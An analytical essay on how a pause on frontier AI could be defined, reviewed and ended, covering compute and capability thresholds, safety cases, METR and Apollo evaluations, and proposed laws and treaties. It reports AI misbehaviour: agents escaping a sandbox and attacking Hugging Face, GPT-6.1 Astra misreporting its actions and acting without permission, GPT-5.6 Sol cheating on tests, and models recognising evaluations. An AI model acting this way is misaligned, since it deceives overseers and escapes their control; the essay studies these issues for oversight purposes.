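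Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which train on different data, test on different text and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a line of code into four tokens and averages 0.75 on them, while another splits it into three and averages 1.0. Both total 3.0, so they predicted the line equally well, but the second looks worse. Testers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, but that would not correct for differences in training data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

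Pachocki also admitted that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would score above zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but 13 percent if it is 0.3. A limit would most need to be accurate for scores near that minimum.

A good perplexity score doesn't guarantee good answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models. Diario TI points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from private code. A limit would need a common test that inspectors could run. Even then, a company could stay within the limit by leaving text like the test out of its training data, which would worsen the model's score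 without making it much less capable at other things.

### Superintelligence and other capabilities

Defining the covered systems by ability comes closest to what people are worried about. The American bill uses compute to define its temporary pause but ability to define its permanent ban on superintelligence. The Standard describes the banned systems as those that surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity.

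The sponsors have not described the ban consistently. The press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary from Sanders and Casar also covers AI that only matches people, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The summary's wording would ban an AI that equalled good professionals at everything without surpassing them at anything, but the press release's wording would not.

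Whether an AI system surpasses people in "most fields" depends on how the fields are counted. A system that beats people in five of ten fields, including mathematics, hasn't surpassed them in most. If mathematics is counted as two fields, algebra and geometry, the same system leads in six of eleven. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* argues that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough tasks becomes unacceptable.

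The definition could cover a system that is highly capable in many fields but only answers questions on a locked-down computer. It could also miss a system that is mediocre at most things but very good at breaking into bank networks, unless the damage could threaten humanity as a whole. Testers can't safely let a system try to disempower humanity, so they would have to infer whether it could from smaller tasks, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising evaluations.

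In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also favours capability thresholds, although he opposes a general pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to limits on compute. A qualified agency would set the levels and would have to solve the same problems of definition.

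### AI that builds AI

Lawmakers could instead restrict the use of AI to develop more AI. This comes closest to a category whose members share a mechanism. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes full recursive self-improvement as AI repeatedly improving its own code, design and training, and moving on to the next improvement or successor without human involvement. If that happened quickly, people would have no time to study one model before it produced the next.

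Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

It is hard to decide how much help counts. On a strict reading, an engineer who asked the new model to fix a typing error in a training program on day ten would break the rule. OpenAI says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, so a ban on all such help would stop work that is already routine. But if lawmakers banned only development "without human involvement", a company could comply by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

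The rule also does not cover a company that builds a dangerous model in the ordinary way, with more chips and human researchers. The waiting period applies only to "much more capable" models, so regulators would still need a way to measure capability.

The American bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Read broadly, that could include a good programming assistant or chip-design software.

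### The size of the developer

Amodei would apply his rules to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, sets a similar limit. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A company's size is easy to check, and exempting small firms spares them the cost of compliance. But a pause based on size alone would cover a supermarket chain training a small model to predict milk sales, which is presumably why California combined size with compute. A revenue threshold would also miss a rich company with no customers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. As training gets cheaper, more small firms will be able to build systems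 that only large firms can build now.

### What a regulator can know before training

A pause on training has to apply to models that don't exist yet. Compute and company size can define its scope because a developer knows its planned compute and last year's revenue before training starts, and an inspector can check both. A rule on using AI to build AI can also apply in advance, since it restricts a model that already exists. The regulator doesn't need to know what the new model will be able to do, but someone must already have tested the model used to build it.

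Developers can partly predict a model's perplexity before training it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final score on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A developer could therefore estimate whether a planned run would cross a perplexity limit, check the score during training and stop before crossing it. The forecast would be less reliable if the developer changed its methods between the small models and the large one.

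Nobody can establish that a model is "more powerful than GPT-4", or superintelligent, until some version of it exists to test. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but later stages may bring out abilities that those versions lacked. These definitions therefore work better for deciding whether to release a model than whether to train it. The American bill bans developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, with up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly break certain provisions. A court might then have to decide which abilities a developer should have foreseen, although developers say they often cannot foresee them.

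Regulators could use compute to choose which training runs to inspect, then use capability tests to decide which models stay on hold. They would still need to test some models below the compute threshold, because a model like DeepSeek V3 would otherwise be released before any regulator had examined it.

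## Reviewing AI models one at a time

Developers currently do most of this testing themselves, under procedures they wrote. Neither the European Union nor California requires government approval before a company releases a new model, so a model can go on sale once the developer's own managers are satisfied with it. By contrast, a new drug can't be sold in the United States until the FDA approves it.

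### From training to release

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model goes through three stages. Researchers first train and test it in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally customers get access. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Much of the later training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also monitors its models in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detectors look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other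 AI models check its reasoning and tool use, and automated investigators can read the whole record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI tested the monitoring system on records from July, when its agents escaped a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to catch.

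Before release, the company compares the model's capabilities with set thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. The software model might count as High if it made break-ins much easier for criminals who already attempt them.

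A High model needs safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. In August 2026, the company said it wanted to develop this framework further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three company policies, found that companies typically planned to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment.

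Outside testers usually work on terms they negotiate with the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, it judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that let four organisations work more closely with its researchers. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

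Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected, saying the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

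When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* quotes him as saying that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI went from one launch to the next too quickly to take proper care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

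The review sometimes stops a release. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse on alignment tests than the model it would have replaced. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. This is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model its customers would dislike, but weaker evidence that it would withhold one that customers would love and that might also be dangerous.

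### Legal duties and voluntary steps

Developers of the largest models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets stated criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

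| Step | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Required, including attempts to make it misbehave | Developer describes its own method and follows it |
| Capability thresholds | In the Code, which developers may choose to sign | Developer describes its own thresholds and follows them |
| Safeguards | Required for serious risks | Developer describes its own safeguards and follows them |
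| Outside testing | In the Code, with exceptions | Voluntary, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Report on the model | In the Code, to the AI Office before release | Required, published by the time of release |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required |

California therefore mostly holds a company to its own promises, which constrains a company less if it promises little. The European Commission has more power because it can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

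OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. For instance, the embedded evaluators are there by agreement, and neither law requires OpenAI to invite them.

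### How a safety case is built

Some developers and researchers want a more demanding review, in which the company has to make a safety case, an argument that its model is safe, and not merely report test results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to justify both building a system and deploying it.

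The developer starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not help anyone break into a hospital's computers". It then breaks that claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer looks for claims with weak evidence and for dangers that the claims don't cover.

Apollo Research, one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, has a similar plan for its assessment. It wants to know whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims it will examine:

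1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo's team can check the first claim against training data and records, and the third against what the models did at work. No single claim would be enough. For example, a model with a clean record may not have had a good opportunity to misbehave yet. If tests prove unreliable, the second claim fails and the case rests on the other three.

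Safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on three kinds of argument: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

Inability is the easiest argument to defend. If the software model can't get into a well-defended network even with expert help, it hardly matters what it would do there. Once it can, the developer has to rely on control or alignment, for which evidence is harder to collect. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on one of the company's later proposals.

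### OpenAI's position on training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier RL run, and that ideally the documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

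Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, in Chinese, is the fullest press account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. After the training team writes its case for a run, a member of another team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must activate a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

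The dissent and the separate vetoes are the best parts of the list, because they give someone the job of finding mistakes and the power to act on them. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He doubts that carrying out the whole list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, though he thinks it would be far better than current practice.

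OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, and no law requires other companies to follow them.

A government could make case-by-case review a legal requirement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests introducing this in steps. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a case that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually need a regulator's approval to begin. He compares this to the approval that some biological experiments and rocket launches already need. Regulators could later decide on releases too. As with new drugs, these activities would be prohibited unless a regulator approved them.

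### GPT-5.6 Sol

An inability argument needs a trustworthy measurement of what the model can do. In June 2026 METR tried to get one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't. METR had access to the model, including its raw reasoning, before release, R&D World reports.

METR measures ability with a "50% time horizon". Testers give the model software tasks and record how long skilled people need for each one. They then estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure measures human working time, not how long the model can keep running.

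METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answers among the test files. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
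| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate too high to be reliable |

The first of the three results is about a day and a half of human work, and the last is nearly seven weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this gap to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person wears boots. The upper end of the middle result's interval is more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

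No method is clearly best. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Real work rarely comes with an answer key, so counting these attempts as successes could overstate its ability. Discarding them removes the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

A company might require stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol's estimate would be well below that threshold by METR's standard method but above it by either of the others. The company could honestly report the standard estimate in a safety case and conclude that it didn't need the extra security.

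METR noticed the problem and published it, as an outside tester should. It fell back on other evidence, including the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check on OpenAI's model relied partly on OpenAI's own results.

### Models that recognise tests

An alignment argument depends on observing how a model behaves. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the observations will mislead the reviewer.

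There is good evidence for the first part. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

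A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily change its behaviour during one. OpenAI's guidelines still call for tracking whether models notice they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and for setting levels of test recognition that would block further progress. If the tracking relies on the model's written reasoning, it will miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

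Reviewers can reduce the problem by using records of ordinary work, as Apollo plans to do for its third claim. When an engineer really needs a program fixed, a model is less likely to treat the task as a test. But ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, and reviewers would not want to create a real chance just to test it.

### Gradings of the companies' frameworks

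SaferAI, a group that specialises in AI risk management, has graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent.

All 12 scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Seven scored zero on internal audits.

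The graders concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded documents rather than conduct, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Anthropic's grades are out of date because the company rewrote its framework in February 2026.

The graders' findings on discretion are most relevant to release decisions. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's September guidelines improve on this by specifying who can veto a run. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

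Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and concern systems with narrow uses. They also report that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. A company could therefore write a precise framework, follow it faithfully and still overlook a serious danger.

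### Westover's argument against safety cases

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a November 2026 post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Alek Westover argues that safety cases are the wrong way to slow AI down at present. Under the system Westover describes, a company must argue convincingly before deploying a model that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

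His first objection is that developing a model can be dangerous even if the company never deploys it. He imagines a magic box that always detects whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with the box, he says, it would be a mistake to rely only on blocking the deployments it flags, because somebody could steal the company's methods, or the model itself, and use them without any safeguards.

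He also thinks such a system may stop work too late. A company that waits until its models are nearly dangerous may find that it can't stop as quickly as it expected, and governments would have little time left to reach an agreement. Rivals also have more reason to believe a company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, than one that promises to stop later. Companies might avoid releasing models or running risky tests on them, and the public would then know less about what AI can do.

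Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let the work continue. He expects companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

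The objection about deployment applies less to OpenAI's current practice than to the system Westover describes, because OpenAI reviews models during training and before internal use. A regulator could also require a safety case to cover theft of the model, and Belfield proposes that companies report their protections against it. These reviews would still not cover a model's indirect effects, such as showing rivals that a new method works.

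Developers can deal with part of the timing problem by leaving a safety margin. SaferAI's graders recommend setting thresholds well below the point of danger, in case abilities appear unexpectedly. A company can also try a method at a smaller scale first, as OpenAI did in August while its largest planned RL run was on hold. Both precautions depend on predicting a larger model from a smaller one, which developers can do only in part.

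The strongest reply to Westover is that a lack of evidence need not favour the developer. If the developer carries the burden of proof and nobody can make a convincing case, the model is not released. Westover comes close to conceding this when he says such review might pause AI for too long, which would delay its benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

Review could be too lenient or too strict, because auditors without a reliable method can make both mistakes. Which is more likely will depend on who carries the burden of proof and whether auditors can refuse approval without losing access or future work. On present evidence, Westover is probably right that leniency is more likely, because developers still decide on their own releases and set most of the terms for outsiders. GPT-6.1 Astra is a single counterexample, and OpenAI made the release decision itself.

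He would prefer cruder limits for now, such as barring companies from using any AI model less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check a model's age without knowing how dangerous it is. But like any category-level rule, this one would also block safe uses, because researchers couldn't use a new model even if it was safe.

### Consequences for a pause

These problems weaken the case for reviewing AI models one at a time, because opponents of a pause argue that review is more accurate. They also weaken the case for any pause that lasts until somebody has assessed the models. If METR can't tell whether Sol's time horizon is 11 hours or 270, it can't tell whether it is under 40 hours, if that were the condition for lifting the pause.

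Westover's long-term plan has the same difficulty. He wants governments to attempt an international ban on AI until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Someone would have to decide when that science exists, and the evidence would presumably include assessments of particular models. A pause that ends on a set date or by a vote avoids this difficulty, but it can end while the assessments are still poor.

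When an assessment is inconclusive, a pause keeps the model off the market, while the current voluntary review lets the developer release it. Poor measurement is therefore a reason to pause if an unexamined model could be catastrophic, and a reason not to pause if any harm would be minor and reversible. But, as in the small model of a pause, stopping is worthwhile only if the tests improve in the meantime.

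That suggests tying the end of a pause to the quality of the tests. The pause might last until independent teams testing the same released models got similar time horizons, even when the models cheated. It might also have to last until the teams could detect misbehaviour deliberately planted in models that recognise tests. Researchers could work on this with existing models, so nobody would have to build a more powerful one to meet these conditions. The methods could still fail on the first stronger model after the pause, so that model would need its own review.

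## Proposed laws and treaties that would pause frontier AI

Campaigners and lawmakers have proposed pausing frontier AI until there are safety protocols, scientific consensus, public support or a new government department. None of the best-known proposals would end the pause when the tests improve.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months", during which AI laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

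Six months was the minimum length of the pause, though it got most of the public discussion. The signatories also wanted the protocols to ensure that AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", almost exactly what IUCN members had demanded of modified organisms in 2004. A committee could write protocols in six months, but nobody knew how to prove that an AI model met that standard. The signatories did not explain what should happen if the protocols were ready but safety had not been proven.

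No leading laboratory agreed to pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", so the company may have done part of what the letter asked without agreeing to pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The same month, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

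Those frameworks are roughly the protocols the signatories had in mind, and companies wrote them without pausing. Opponents of a pause can fairly cite this, though supporters can cite the low grades SaferAI gave the frameworks. Since nobody paused, the episode provides no evidence about how a pause on AI would end.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement, which tens of thousands of people signed. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control. The prohibition would have no minimum period, and developers could still build stronger models that fall short of superintelligence.

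The signatories did not say who would certify that either condition had been met. To certify the first, someone would have to choose which scientists to count and decide how many of them may disagree. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. There is clearly no consensus that superintelligence would be safe when that many researchers hold this view, but if only 10 percent held it, it would be much harder to say whether there was one.

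Choosing the scientists is also awkward, because many of those who know frontier models best work for companies that want to build superintelligence. If they vote, outsiders may distrust the result, but without them the panel loses much of the available expertise.

Evidence of public support is just as open to interpretation. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on about 45 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive measures passed. These results don't show what voters think of superintelligence, because they were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

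A treaty could make both conditions workable. For instance, governments could appoint a scientific panel, require nine-tenths of its members to agree, and then have each country's parliament vote. Those choices would be somewhat arbitrary, and people who signed the same statement might well disagree about them.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is far more specific. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty sorts training runs by compute:

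- Nobody could carry out a run above 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make a training run of any given size more capable. They would also restrict research on AI algorithms, since it produces those better methods. People could keep using existing models.

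The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence without the risk of catastrophe, which the drafters estimate could take "potentially decades". Finke reports that one condition for ending it is expert consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. This condition has the same weakness as the consensus in the 2025 Statement, but the treaty would at least be run by an executive council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and could add other powerful countries. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the treaty, so that it stays flexible. Two governments could therefore make a decision that would require a three-quarters majority at the whaling commission.

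They also considered licensing and rejected it. A regulator can license superintelligence safely only if someone knows how to tell whether it is safe, and they say nobody does, "including regulators or an international standards body". They agree that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence because a mistake could be permanent. Westover makes much the same argument against safety cases.

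### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The main American bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development while the department gets started. Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

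The sponsors and the press have described the condition for ending the pause differently. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the pause would last until a federal regulator has established safety rules. The later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that the regulator must be "up and running" and have a process for reviewing models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the House bill requires a "fully staffed" department.

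Requiring the department to be "fully staffed" rather than just up and running could add years to the pause. A large department nearly always has vacancies, so it might never be fully staffed in the strict sense, while one with a director and 50 employees could reasonably claim to be up and running. Even getting that far can take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

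The president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write undemanding rules. Requiring a review process makes it harder to shorten the pause this way, because the department would need some way to examine models, though it could still examine them badly.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that, after the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval for each model before deployment. The department could order a company to take a dangerous system offline, modify it or disable it. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. Individuals could face prison and a ten-year ban from the industry.

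The bill's ban on superintelligence would stay in force unless Congress repealed it, even if experts agreed that they could build superintelligence safely. The bill is stricter on this point than the 2025 Statement.

Sanders had already proposed a different kind of pause with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress enacts a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, that law would also have to expressly end the moratorium. This condition adds little, because Congress can repeal its laws at any time. The moratorium would have no expiry date and no outside test for ending it, so it is hard to distinguish from a ban that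 its sponsors hope to repeal.

### The bill's prospects

The superintelligence bill was introduced in the Senate on 23 September and in the House a day later, and both versions are still in committee. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it.

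According to Landes, Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants her party to put a pause, regulation and the ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Unpassed bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill. President Trump would probably veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

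The administration is very unlikely to halt frontier AI development, because it opposes much milder measures. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes some measures on national security. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* explains that in June Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release.

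It has also promoted this position abroad. Forkast reports that in early September all 20 members of the G20 endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI. Michael Kratsios, one of two American officials who hosted the talks, argued that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The United States and China, which MIRI expects to lead its treaty, both belong to the G20, so both have endorsed advice against creating the kind of institution the treaty would need.

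### Halting the production of training chips

The "hardwired pause", proposed in a report in autumn 2026, would halt the production of chips able to train new models. Anyone with enough chips can start a training run, but very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and most of those belong to one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Inspectors would therefore find it much easier to watch these factories than every data centre in the world.

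Companies would still need chips to run the models they already have. Running a model takes much the same arithmetic as training one, so designers would have to prevent training in some way other than limiting the arithmetic a chip can do. One way is to build a finished model's weights permanently into the circuits. The resulting chip can run that model but can't train a new one.

A halt to chip production would still leave developers with enough chips to train new models for years. Governments would also have to monitor those chips or accept that development would slow rather than stop.

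Halting chip production would reduce the burst of development when the pause ended, because companies, unlike the developer in Gan's model, could not stockpile training chips in the meantime. But factories could take a long time to restart, so a mistaken pause would be slow to undo.

Governments could enforce a pause by halting production, and could combine this with any of the conditions above for lifting the pause. The answers to the four questions for a conditional pause would then depend on the condition they chose.

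### The proposals on the four questions

| Proposal | Can somebody meet the condition during the pause? | Can opponents agree on whether it holds? | Who decides? | What if it fails or nobody decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Protocols, yes; proof of safety, probably not | On the date, yes; on safety, no | Laboratories and unnamed experts | Not settled |
| Statement, 2025 | Unknown | No | Nobody named | Prohibition continues |
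| MIRI's draft treaty | Perhaps, over decades | Only if they trust the same experts | Presumably the executive council | Halt continues |
| Data centre bill, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Congress | Moratorium continues |
| Superintelligence bill, 2026: the pause | Yes, unless "fully staffed" is read strictly | Mostly | Presumably the new department, then the courts | Pause continues |
| Superintelligence bill, 2026: the ban | It has no condition | Not applicable | Congress | Ban continues |

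The two bills do best because officials can write rules and Congress can pass a law without any scientific breakthrough. But a department can start operating while AI is as dangerous as before, so the bills' conditions for ending the pause are only loosely connected to the reason for pausing. The treaty's condition is much more closely tied to that reason but much harder to verify. Finke found the same tension among the conditions he graded.

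The superintelligence bill partly makes up for this by requiring approval of each system after the pause, though how much that helps depends on how reliable the approvals are. If METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol are typical, the new department would have to review models before anyone had a dependable way to measure them. The sponsors could address this by adding a requirement for lifting the pause, such as a successful trial of the department's tests on models that companies have already released.

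### A pause that never ends

Opponents worry that a "temporary" pause on AI would become permanent. The whaling moratorium offers some precedent, since it is still in force more than 35 years after its review was due. Every pause in the table except perhaps the one in the 2023 letter would continue by default. Officials would also have a strong reason to leave a pause in place year after year, because the public would blame them if they lifted it shortly before a disaster, while nobody could identify the patients whom an untrained model would have helped to cure.

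Enforcing a pause is also dangerous in itself. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would have to track chips, inspect data centres and forbid some kinds of research, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

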